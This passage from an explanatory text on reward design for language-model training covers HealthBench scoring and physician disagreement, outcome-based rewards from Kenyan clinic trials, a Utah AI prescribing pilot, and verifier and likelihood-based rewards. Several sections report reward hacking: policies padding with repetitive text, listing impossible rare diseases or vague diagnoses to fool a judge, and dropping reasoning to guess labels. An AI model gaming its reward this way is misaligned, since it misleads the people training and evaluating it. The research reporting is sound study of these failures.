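Suppose 60% of users who submit a letter want light corrections and 40% want a rewrite, and that an answer is worth 1 to a user who wanted it and 0 to anyone else. Light corrections then have an average reward of 0.6 and rewrites 0.4, so a policy that maximises the reward corrects every letter lightly and gives 40% of users an answer they didn't want. Asking users which they want would serve everyone, but it takes an extra message. If that delay reduces the value of the eventual answer to 0.8, asking is still the best policy. If 90% of users want light corrections, however, correcting every letter lightly is better, because its average reward is 0.9.

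To write this reward as a program, someone would have to know the shares and the values for each kind of request. People's ratings are one way to estimate them. The task is much easier when users state their wishes in the prompt, but many people ask for help because they haven't worked out what they want.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

For medical answers, HealthBench's solution is to have physicians write down what a good reply to each conversation would contain. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that compares itself with HealthBench, they wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation with one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets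 it. The score is

$$s=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0}p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test that anyone can run, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin. She is afraid of needles and asks what she should know. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

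The maximum is 22 points. A reply that covers everything but invents a clinical fact gets 14, for a score of 0.64. An honest reply that explains the insulin and the monitoring but omits the needles and the doses gets 12, or 0.55. The first reply loses the same 8 points whether the invented fact is harmless or could put her in hospital, so its higher score doesn't necessarily mean it is better.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people write and weight its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another, and because nothing formally links a criterion to the strength of the medical evidence behind it. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines. That should help where a guideline exists, such as for choosing a drug, but it seems less likely to settle how much to tell a frightened patient at once.

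Benchmarks even differ in how they add up the points. *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of them, whereas HealthBench gives partial credit from the first criterion met. HealthBench also gives more weight to some qualities by having more criteria for them. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, but only 8% concern the quality of communication, which matters a great deal to someone helping an unconscious neighbour.

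### How often physicians agree

To check whether the judge could be trusted, OpenAI had physicians grade replies against 34 criteria for behaviours that physicians had agreed were important. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

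The physicians agreed on more than three quarters of cases, but chance could account for much of that. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who gave verdicts at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The physicians' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. On macro F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. So the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But the comparison covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which should be the easy ones, and not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

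Disagreement among physicians depends mostly on the case, rather than on a few harsh graders or vague criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion's identity for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

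Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate group process, physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty within medicine itself | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on whether a reply had handled an open medical question well. They had much more trouble agreeing about replies to people who had left out something relevant, as the neighbour's rescuer did. This fits Majumdar's distinction between gaps that more context would close and gaps that it would not. It suggests that some of the disagreement is avoidable, but only a small part, because the labels explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replies about emergency referrals had one of the highest disagreement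 rates of the seven groups of criteria, at 25.8%.

Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent in their own grading, but no physician graded the same case twice, so we cannot tell how much from the data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline category, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

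Physicians agreed most about replies that were clearly good. They split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts on a reply were favourable, although this is partly by construction, since unanimous approval leaves no room for a split. The pattern is still a problem for training, because GRPO needs reliable verdicts on groups of answers that are often close in quality, and physicians are least reliable on those comparisons.

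### Doctors as a baseline

OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies to HealthBench conversations. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13. Those who could start from the replies of September 2024 models scored 0.31, and those who started from the replies of April 2025 models scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 for those models alone. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

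The models outscored the doctors, but the doctors' score of 0.13 is hardly a believable estimate of how well they advise people. A doctor who types four sensible sentences will miss most of a list of 11 criteria, and most doctors don't usually give advice by typing replies to strangers. The result is better evidence that models write thorough replies, and that by April 2025 physicians could no longer improve those replies as measured by the criteria.

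Scores also depend on the judge. When the Inspect Evals team reran the full test with the smaller GPT-4o mini as judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's paper, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.22. The gap between the two models shrank by more than a third. Some of the change may come from the models' replies, which the team generated afresh.

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians in 525 cases. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), the test covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, and physicians wrote the conversations and scored them at several levels.

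Its score includes an adjustment for length because, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks by an open collaboration, length can influence automated grading. Under a rubric, every extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion that earns points, and padding loses no points unless a criterion penalises it. The adjustment removes some of that advantage, but someone has to decide how much to deduct for an extra paragraph, and the right length differs between a literature summary and an answer to a question about a dose.

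OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 in its ChatGPT for Clinicians product scored 59.0, higher than physicians with unlimited time and full web access, according to iatroX's *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly*. Those conditions were generous to the physicians, but OpenAI designed the scoring and was also launching the product.

By November 2026 the original HealthBench no longer separated the leading models well, so *InclusionMed* left it out of its index. It kept HealthBench Professional as one of five equally weighted tests. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average across the five, 49.1 out of 100. On HealthBench Professional, the index's top ten models all scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decisions. The models may be better at communication, or the criteria for it may be easier to satisfy.

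### Exam marks

Models now score so high on medical exams that the exams can measure little further improvement. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from the company OpenEvidence achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a collection of exam questions, in September 2026. *InclusionMed* dropped three other tests of medical knowledge because models' scores were already too close to the maximum.

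An exam question contains the relevant facts, and its author has chosen one correct answer, so a program can grade responses and developers can use the question for RLVR. Other medical tasks are also checkable to some degree. *InclusionMed* has a private set of 312 published hospital cases whose withheld final diagnoses serve as reference answers. In PhysicianBench, another of its tests, an agent works in a simulated patient record. A program can then check the record for the required actions, but a judge grades the agent's reasoning and notes.

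People who ask about their own symptoms have to decide which ones to mention, understand the reply and act on it, and an exam tests none of these steps. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, studied the difference between exams and use by the general public in a randomised experiment on language models as medical assistants (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). In a commentary on this and related research, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care).

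Ranji points out that clinicians spend years learning to diagnose from unstructured, incomplete information, and argues that patient-facing systems should be judged in real triage situations. Better models may well change the verdict, but a reward computed from the model's text alone would still leave out what the user chose to tell the model and did next.

### Could patient outcomes be the reward?

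A developer who wants healthier patients might skip the rubrics and reward the model when patients recover. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, suggest what this would involve. Both tested AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. GPT-4.1 also graded visits, and its grades showed larger reductions of 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference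 that was not statistically significant. Penda and OpenAI employees wrote the study.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, but neither result was distinguishable from no effect.

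Expert reviewers did see an improvement in the records. Their odds of judging the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group, and their odds of judging the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. Better decisions may have prevented a few failures, too few for a trial of this size to detect, or the reviewers may have been rewarding better notes. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and a developer who trains a model on reviewers' scores would need to know which is right.

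A larger trial would help, but it would need many thousands of patients to compare just two ways of giving care. The existing trial's central estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more to allow for patients of the same clinician having similar results. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients.

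Training would need far more outcomes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 5.3 million answers. Penda's clinics see a little over 1,000 patients a day, so they would need about 14 years to supply one outcome for each answer. If each of the run's 10,400 updates had to wait 14 days for its results, the run would last about 400 years.

GRPO would also be difficult to use because it compares several responses to the same prompt, and a patient can only receive one course of treatment. A group of 16 similar patients might be used instead. But if 2% of treatments fail, there would be no failures in about 72% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. In most of the other groups, one treatment would fail, and the update would discourage the advice that patient's clinician had received, even if it was excellent.

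The clinician may not have followed the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. A chatbot's developer has even less information, because most users never report what they did or how they fared. Training on outcomes also requires deliberately varying the medical advice, which few people would accept.

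Outcomes are more useful as an occasional check on the proxy than as the reward itself. If replies with higher rubric scores led to fewer treatment failures in a large trial, that would be good reason to trust the rubric. These checks are also slow. The journal accepted the Penda trial in June 2026, almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled, and by then GPT-4o was several generations old.

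### Physician review in Utah

Regulators have to decide whether an AI system may treat patients long before anyone has outcome data on that scale. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

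The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a bad choice could do. The contract, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm. It also states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

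The physicians do the job that an answer key does in mathematics, although they are overseeing a finished product and their verdicts need not become a training reward. They can catch a prescription that another doctor would consider wrong, but their approval doesn't establish that the patient's skin will clear. After the 500th patient, most prescriptions will reach the pharmacy without a physician's review, and the case for allowing that will rest largely on what physicians thought of the earlier ones.

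## Can training on checkable tasks replace a reward model?

A developer who has no program for grading helpfulness could try to avoid a preference reward model in two ways. The first, transfer, is to train on mathematics, where a program can compute the reward, and hope that conversation improves too. The second, conversion, is to attach a reference answer to an open-ended task so that new answers can be checked against it.

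### From mathematics to conversation

Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change the prompts and the reward at the same time, so they can't show which one made the difference. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) changed them separately. Every run in its main experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no training as an assistant, used the same PPO settings, and trained on 5,000 prompts for 15 epochs.

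The prompts included competition mathematics problems and questions from the web with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering. They also included ordinary chat requests with no reference answer, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a small trained model compared answers to the web questions with the references. In other runs, a preference reward model scored the whole response without the reference answer.

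In the table below, MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests Python. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test conversation. In both, a language model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of wins. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts this percentage for response length.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
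| No training (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, program checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer-checking model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the model's conversation score on AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 29.9, but training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, another team's model of the same size, was trained on 230,000 of the web questions, 46 times as many prompts, and scored 30.3. With chat requests and a reward model, the score kept rising as prompts were added, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the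 larger sets also meant more updates.

Much of the transfer may have come from the model learning to finish its answers. The base model hit the length limit on 26% of Arena-Hard prompts before mathematics training and 3% after. Yin and colleagues also repeated some runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. Training it on program-checked mathematics raised AlpacaEval only from 20.8 to 23.3 and Arena-Hard from 26.0 to 27.2, while training it on chat requests with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. A developer who starts from a working assistant should probably expect transfer closer to the Llama result.

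The table also shows a surprisingly small advantage for the program checker over the reward model in mathematics. On identical problems, training with the reward model raised the MATH500 score by 7.2 points, and training with the program checker raised it by 8.2. The chat run did about as well, although only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correctness and good reasoning.

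Another possible explanation is that the base model could already solve these problems, and almost any sensible reward would have made it do so more reliably. Results on AIME, a harder mathematics contest, give this explanation some support. In a single attempt, the base model solved 7.7% of the problems, the chat-trained model 11.7% and the mathematics-trained model 14.3%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 33%, the chat-trained model 37% and the mathematics-trained model 39%. So the base model could already solve many of the problems it usually got wrong, though the trained models kept a lead of a few points. The program checker still had an advantage on these hard problems, where correctness is presumably harder to recognise from the text.

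### How far the comparison goes

These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and wrote single replies without extended reasoning, and most configurations were trained only once. Larger models might transfer more, but there is little sign of this in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval after training on program-checked mathematics and 63.6 after training on chat requests with a reward model.

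No people rated the conversations. When Yin and colleagues replaced the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for the mathematics run and 21.9 for the chat run. The chat run still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained model also wrote longer replies, with a median of 729 tokens against 434. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because the chat run still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. But if the reward model and both judges give higher scores to a confident tone, for example, the chat run would score higher without being more useful.

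Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in open-ended conversation require a reward model. Their design can't quite establish this. Chat requests have no reference answers, so every run that used them also used a reward model. The runs do show that rewarding the final answer was not enough, and that rewarding the whole response worked much better. A judge with a rubric, or a program that compares the response with a good example, might also have worked.

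Developers can use both kinds of training. One 4-billion-parameter model was trained first on program-checked mathematics and then on chat requests scored by a reward model. It had the best MATH500 score of the runs at that size, 83.2, and scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but its AlpacaEval score of 48.8 was well below that of the chat-only run.

### A model that checks for a match

Tasks are easiest to convert into checkable ones when an expert has already written the answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, took 638,000 college-level exam questions covering at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and psychology. They removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference answer. The policy answered in its own words, and a second language model checked whether its answer matched the reference.

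The checking model receives the question $x$, the reference answer $a$ and only the last non-empty line of the response, $y_T$. It outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward can be that verdict or, in the "soft" version, essentially the probability of a 1:

$$r=\pi_\phi(1\mid x,a,y_T)$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the checking model. A doubtful match might then earn 0.6 instead of all or nothing.

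This is a narrower job than judging an answer from scratch. The model has to recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but it doesn't have to work out what is wrong with the patient. It can also check answers to many questions that simple rules can't handle. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of their school mathematics problems and 45.4% of their multi-subject questions had a single numerical term as the answer.

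In the scaling experiment, as the number of training questions increased from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy on the multi-subject test rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the checking model but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with a rule-based reward. The rule was a weak baseline because it only checked whether the response contained the reference text, but the steady gain with the checking model is encouraging.

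However, the test was not fully independent of the training, because the checking model was trained on 160,000 verdicts from the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the test. Qwen's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, and Su and colleagues report in the 2026 version of the paper that strong models also agree well with human evaluators when given a reference answer.

So the grader is again a learned model, which can be fooled. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection, and it is plausible, since judges have approved an answer consisting only of a colon. The reference answer limits the problem by giving the grader something definite to compare the response with.

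Removing the options from a multiple-choice question can also change the question. "Which of these drugs can cause a dry cough?" has many right answers once the list is gone, but the reference still contains only one. Because the checking model receives only the last line, a response that would alarm a patient could still earn the full reward if it ends with the right diagnosis.

### The policy's own probability as the reward

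Zhou and colleagues drop the separate checking model. In their method, VeriFree, the policy first writes its reasoning, $z$. A program puts the reference answer $a^*$ where the policy's own answer would go and runs the policy over the text once, to read off the probability of each reference token. The reward is their product:

$$r_{\text{VeriFree}}=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x,z,a^*_{<t})$$

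VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy writes the exact right answer after its reasoning. Suppose that, after some reasoning, the policy would write the right answer, "6", in 30% of attempts. Ordinary RLVR samples one attempt and gives a reward of 1 or 0, while VeriFree gives 0.3 directly. If "6" is the only wording that counts as right, the two rewards are equal on average, and VeriFree's is less noisy.

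On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% after VeriFree training and 65.9% after training with a checking model. On the health questions, however, training with the checking model gave higher scores at all three model sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

Multiplying the token probabilities makes the reward tiny for long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, which is very high for ordinary prose, the whole answer has a probability below one in a billion, so every piece of reasoning receives almost no reward. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which excludes almost any reply to a patient.

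*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average of the token probabilities instead of their product. In the paper's example, the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one response, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products differ by a factor of five because of one unlikely token, which might only be an unexpected synonym, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the average probability that the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning, so the reward is small when the answer was already easy to guess.

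Yu and colleagues tested the reward by asking people to mark responses to 100 prompts as right or wrong. On the general questions, a rule-based checker ranked a right response above a wrong one 61% of the time (counting ties as half), and a trained checking model did so 69% of the time. The average probability did clearly better than both. But training with it led to only a slightly higher average score over seven benchmarks than training with the checking model, 53.6 against 52.0.

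For long answers such as mathematical proofs, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, take the logarithm of the probability. This turns the product into a sum, so two very improbable answers can still have usefully different rewards. Their method, JEPO, gets its name from Jensen's inequality:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

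The left side is the logarithm of the probability that the policy produces the reference answer, with that probability averaged over all the reasoning it might write first. This is hard to optimise directly, so JEPO raises the right side instead, which is easy to estimate from samples and can never exceed the left. Another version averages the probabilities over several samples before taking the logarithm, which brings the right side closer to the left.

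The JEPO update also has a term that trains the policy to write the reference answer after whatever reasoning it has produced. Zhou and colleagues object that this can teach the policy to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that seven apples are left and the reference answer is six, the update still pushes the policy to write "six" after that reasoning. VeriFree has a similar term but multiplies it by the probability of the reference answer, so the term has little effect when the reasoning makes that answer unlikely.

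### What happens with long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. On short mathematics answers, all of them did about as well as a program checker when the model gave its most likely answer. Their results differed on long answers, which the researchers tested using proofs and a collection of general instructions.

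The models learned nothing about proofs from VeriFree's product reward, as its formula would suggest. The logarithmic rewards made the reference proofs more probable, but only as much as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the reference. During training, the models almost stopped reasoning. In the Llama run on proofs, the written reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, including the formatting. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

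The models had therefore fallen back on imitation. More training might change that. Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, and JEPO eventually did better than fine-tuning on long proofs. But both groups measured success on these proofs by the probability the model assigned to the reference text. An excellent proof can share few sentences with the reference, and this is even more true of an excellent letter of condolence.

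The policy is itself a trained network, so a learned model still produces the reward in all these methods. This model is harder to exploit than a separate grader in one respect, because the policy can't choose the text whose probability determines the reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which the policy could choose that text. A response that passed a program's checks earned a bonus if the starting model assigned it a high probability. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

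### Scoring parts of a good example

A program can also compare a reply with selected parts of a reference text. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried this on the kind of open-ended requests for which Yin and colleagues had only a reward model. A language model lists the key points that a reply should cover and picks out keywords for each from a reference reply. During training, a program finds those keywords in the new reply and scores how well their order matches:

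$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

$M$ is the number of key points. $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the sequences of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and in the new reply, and LCS is the longest sequence that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has "ambulance, airway, breathing" and the reply has "ambulance, breathing, airway", the longest shared sequence has two words and the score is two thirds. Repeating "ambulance" five times would lower the score, because it makes the reply's sequence longer.

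A second score comes from short Python functions that the language model also writes in advance. These functions check measurable features such as length and formatting, but like the simple grading program for the unconscious neighbour, they can't detect a reversed meaning. The reward is the average of the two scores.

The results are better than that weakness would suggest. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five tests of conversation and instruction-following. The keyword method scored 39.8, against 37.3 for a reward model, 37.2 for a judge with a rubric and 36.7 for RLPR. Yin and colleagues used the same reward model in their main runs. About four fifths of the keyword method's lead over the reward model came from two tests of whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, which favor a reward that checks length and format. On AlpacaEval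 and Arena-Hard, the keyword method led by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Even so, matching the reward model weakens the claim that improving on open-ended tasks requires one during training. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference replies, keywords and style checks. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini with human feedback, so people's preferences reached the new policy through the text it was learning to resemble. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of the same replies, with no reinforcement learning, scored 36.3, within a point of the policy trained with the reward model.

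When a model learns by copying examples, the quality of those examples clearly matters. In Yin and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, an existing collection, produced an AlpacaEval score of 2.6, below the 4.3 the model scored without fine-tuning. The two results aren't directly comparable because the base models and tests differ.

### Medical questions with set answers

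Medicine has plenty of material that can be converted into checkable tasks. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 23,500 multiple-choice medical questions, using a program to check the chosen option. This training raised the model's average score on four medical tests from 60.0 to 62.7.

They then added a learned model that scores the steps of the reasoning. Their method ranks all the right answers to a question above the wrong ones and uses the learned score only to order the answers within each group, so good reasoning can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. This raised the average to 65.2.

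The arrangement depends heavily on the program being correct. If the program rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every accepted one, however good its reasoning. When all the answers to a question are correct, the learned score alone decides the update, so the policy can still learn to produce whatever the learned model scores highly. In longer runs on mathematics, the learned scores rose and the answers nearly doubled in length, while accuracy fell by half a point.

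Doctors, unlike exam candidates, have to find the relevant facts themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made this search part of the task. It used 959 pathology cases from a Chinese journal and a medical website, each with a confirmed diagnosis. The policy reads the patient's history and a description of what the pathologist saw under the microscope, ranks possible diagnoses and requests further tests. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

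If the confirmed diagnosis is in position $i$ of a list of $N$, the main part of the reward is

$$R_d=\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and if it isn't on the list, this part is 0. The setting $\tau$ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. At the value used for the first list, 0.8, a confirmed diagnosis at the top of a list of three earns 0.73, one in second place 0.21 and one in third place 0.06. Naming only that diagnosis earns 1. The policy therefore has a reason to put likely diseases first and to keep the list short. A small bonus rewards requests for tests that could tell the listed diseases apart.

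The confirmed diagnosis in each case is real, but a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks whether a listed diagnosis matches it. Only 287 of the cases came with real test results, so another model, DeepSeek-R1, generates the missing ones from the confirmed diagnosis and a database that links diseases to laboratory markers.

The policy learned to exploit this setup. It added rare diseases to every list, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex, because rare diseases were occasionally correct. It also gave diagnoses so vague that the judge matched them to many diseases. Hua and colleagues added a penalty for contradictions. To catch vague diagnoses, they used the diagnoses that the original doctors had considered and rejected. If a proposed diagnosis also matches most of those, it is too broad to be useful. Only 384 of the cases listed rejected diagnoses.

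This covers more of a doctor's work than an exam question does, and the confirmed diagnosis is a better reference than one expert's opinion of a reply. But missing a cancer and missing a harmless lump both earn 0, and the formula doesn't account for the cost or discomfort of a test. It also leaves out explaining the result to the patient and deciding on treatment.

### How much expert work can be converted?

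Su and colleagues present their method as a step towards training in complex and noisy real-world domains, and optimism seems reasonable. Much expert work leads to a statement, such as a diagnosis or the rule that governs a contract, that someone can compare with an accepted answer. Wei's front-loading applies here too, since an expert has to write each reference only once. Fairly small models also seem able to make the comparison.

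These experiments don't test the much bigger claim that most expert work can be turned into checkable tasks. Their questions come largely from exams, textbook-style web pages and published cases, where someone had already selected problems with a definite answer. A fair test would take a random week of a doctor's or lawyer's tasks and count how many can be converted. Success on 48 exam subjects shows that the method works across many fields, but not that it works across the range of tasks people do in those fields.

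Yin and colleagues' web questions, which cover many subjects and have already been converted to have set answers, give a more direct measure of what conversion loses. Replacing a checking model that compared final answers with a reward model that scored the whole response raised AlpacaEval from 35.1 to 47.8 and Arena-Hard from 65.9 to 73.7. Mathematics scores moved by at most 1.5 points, but scores on both Python tests fell by about six. Responses to the same question evidently differed in ways that affected the conversation scores but that the answer check did not measure.

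Converting a subjective task into a checkable one can also damage the reasoning it was meant to train. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded a model for matching a set label on a question of judgement. After about 70 training steps, the model's written reasoning began to shrink towards nothing, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. Working through the steps usually helps a model reach the answer in mathematics, but with a subjective label it may do better by learning which label the annotators tend to choose.

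The objection that converting medical advice into a checkable task drops what mattered seems right about the reply as a whole but too strong about its parts. A reference answer can establish that the unconscious neighbour needs an ambulance, and training on that is useful. But it doesn't show how many questions to ask first, and it misses the gap between answering exam questions and helping real users, which the Oxford-led team studied.

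A full reference reply, like those GPT-4o-mini wrote for Jiang and colleagues' experiment, covers more of this, but a better reply that makes different points earns less than a close match. This matters little for a 7-billion-parameter model that can learn from a stronger one. A developer training the strongest model available has no better model to write the references, and would need a reward that gives higher scores to replies better than its references.

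## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

People can often tell which of two replies is better even when they couldn't have written either. A reward model trained on such choices can therefore give its highest score to a reply better than any stored example.

The most direct way to use this ability would be to ask people to score every answer during training. A small run of 60 rounds with 1,024 answers each produces 61,440 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or a year of full-time work. Each round's answers also have to be scored before the policy can write the next round's. Thirty people reading in parallel would take over an hour per round, while the processors sat idle. Commercial rounds can be larger. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the company StepFun, describes sampling 4,096 answers per round for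 preference tasks, which would take one person about 137 hours to read.

Developers therefore collect people's judgements before training and fit a network that predicts them, which can then score millions of new answers.

### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 training prompts gave at least 198,000 comparisons. Many other teams show raters two answers at a time. Choices from different raters are easier to combine than marks out of ten because the raters don't need a common standard. One person's seven may be another's five, but both can say which of two cover letters they would rather send.

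To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and swap its final layer, which predicts the next token, for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. They then adjust the weights so that the chosen answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use it in essentially this form:

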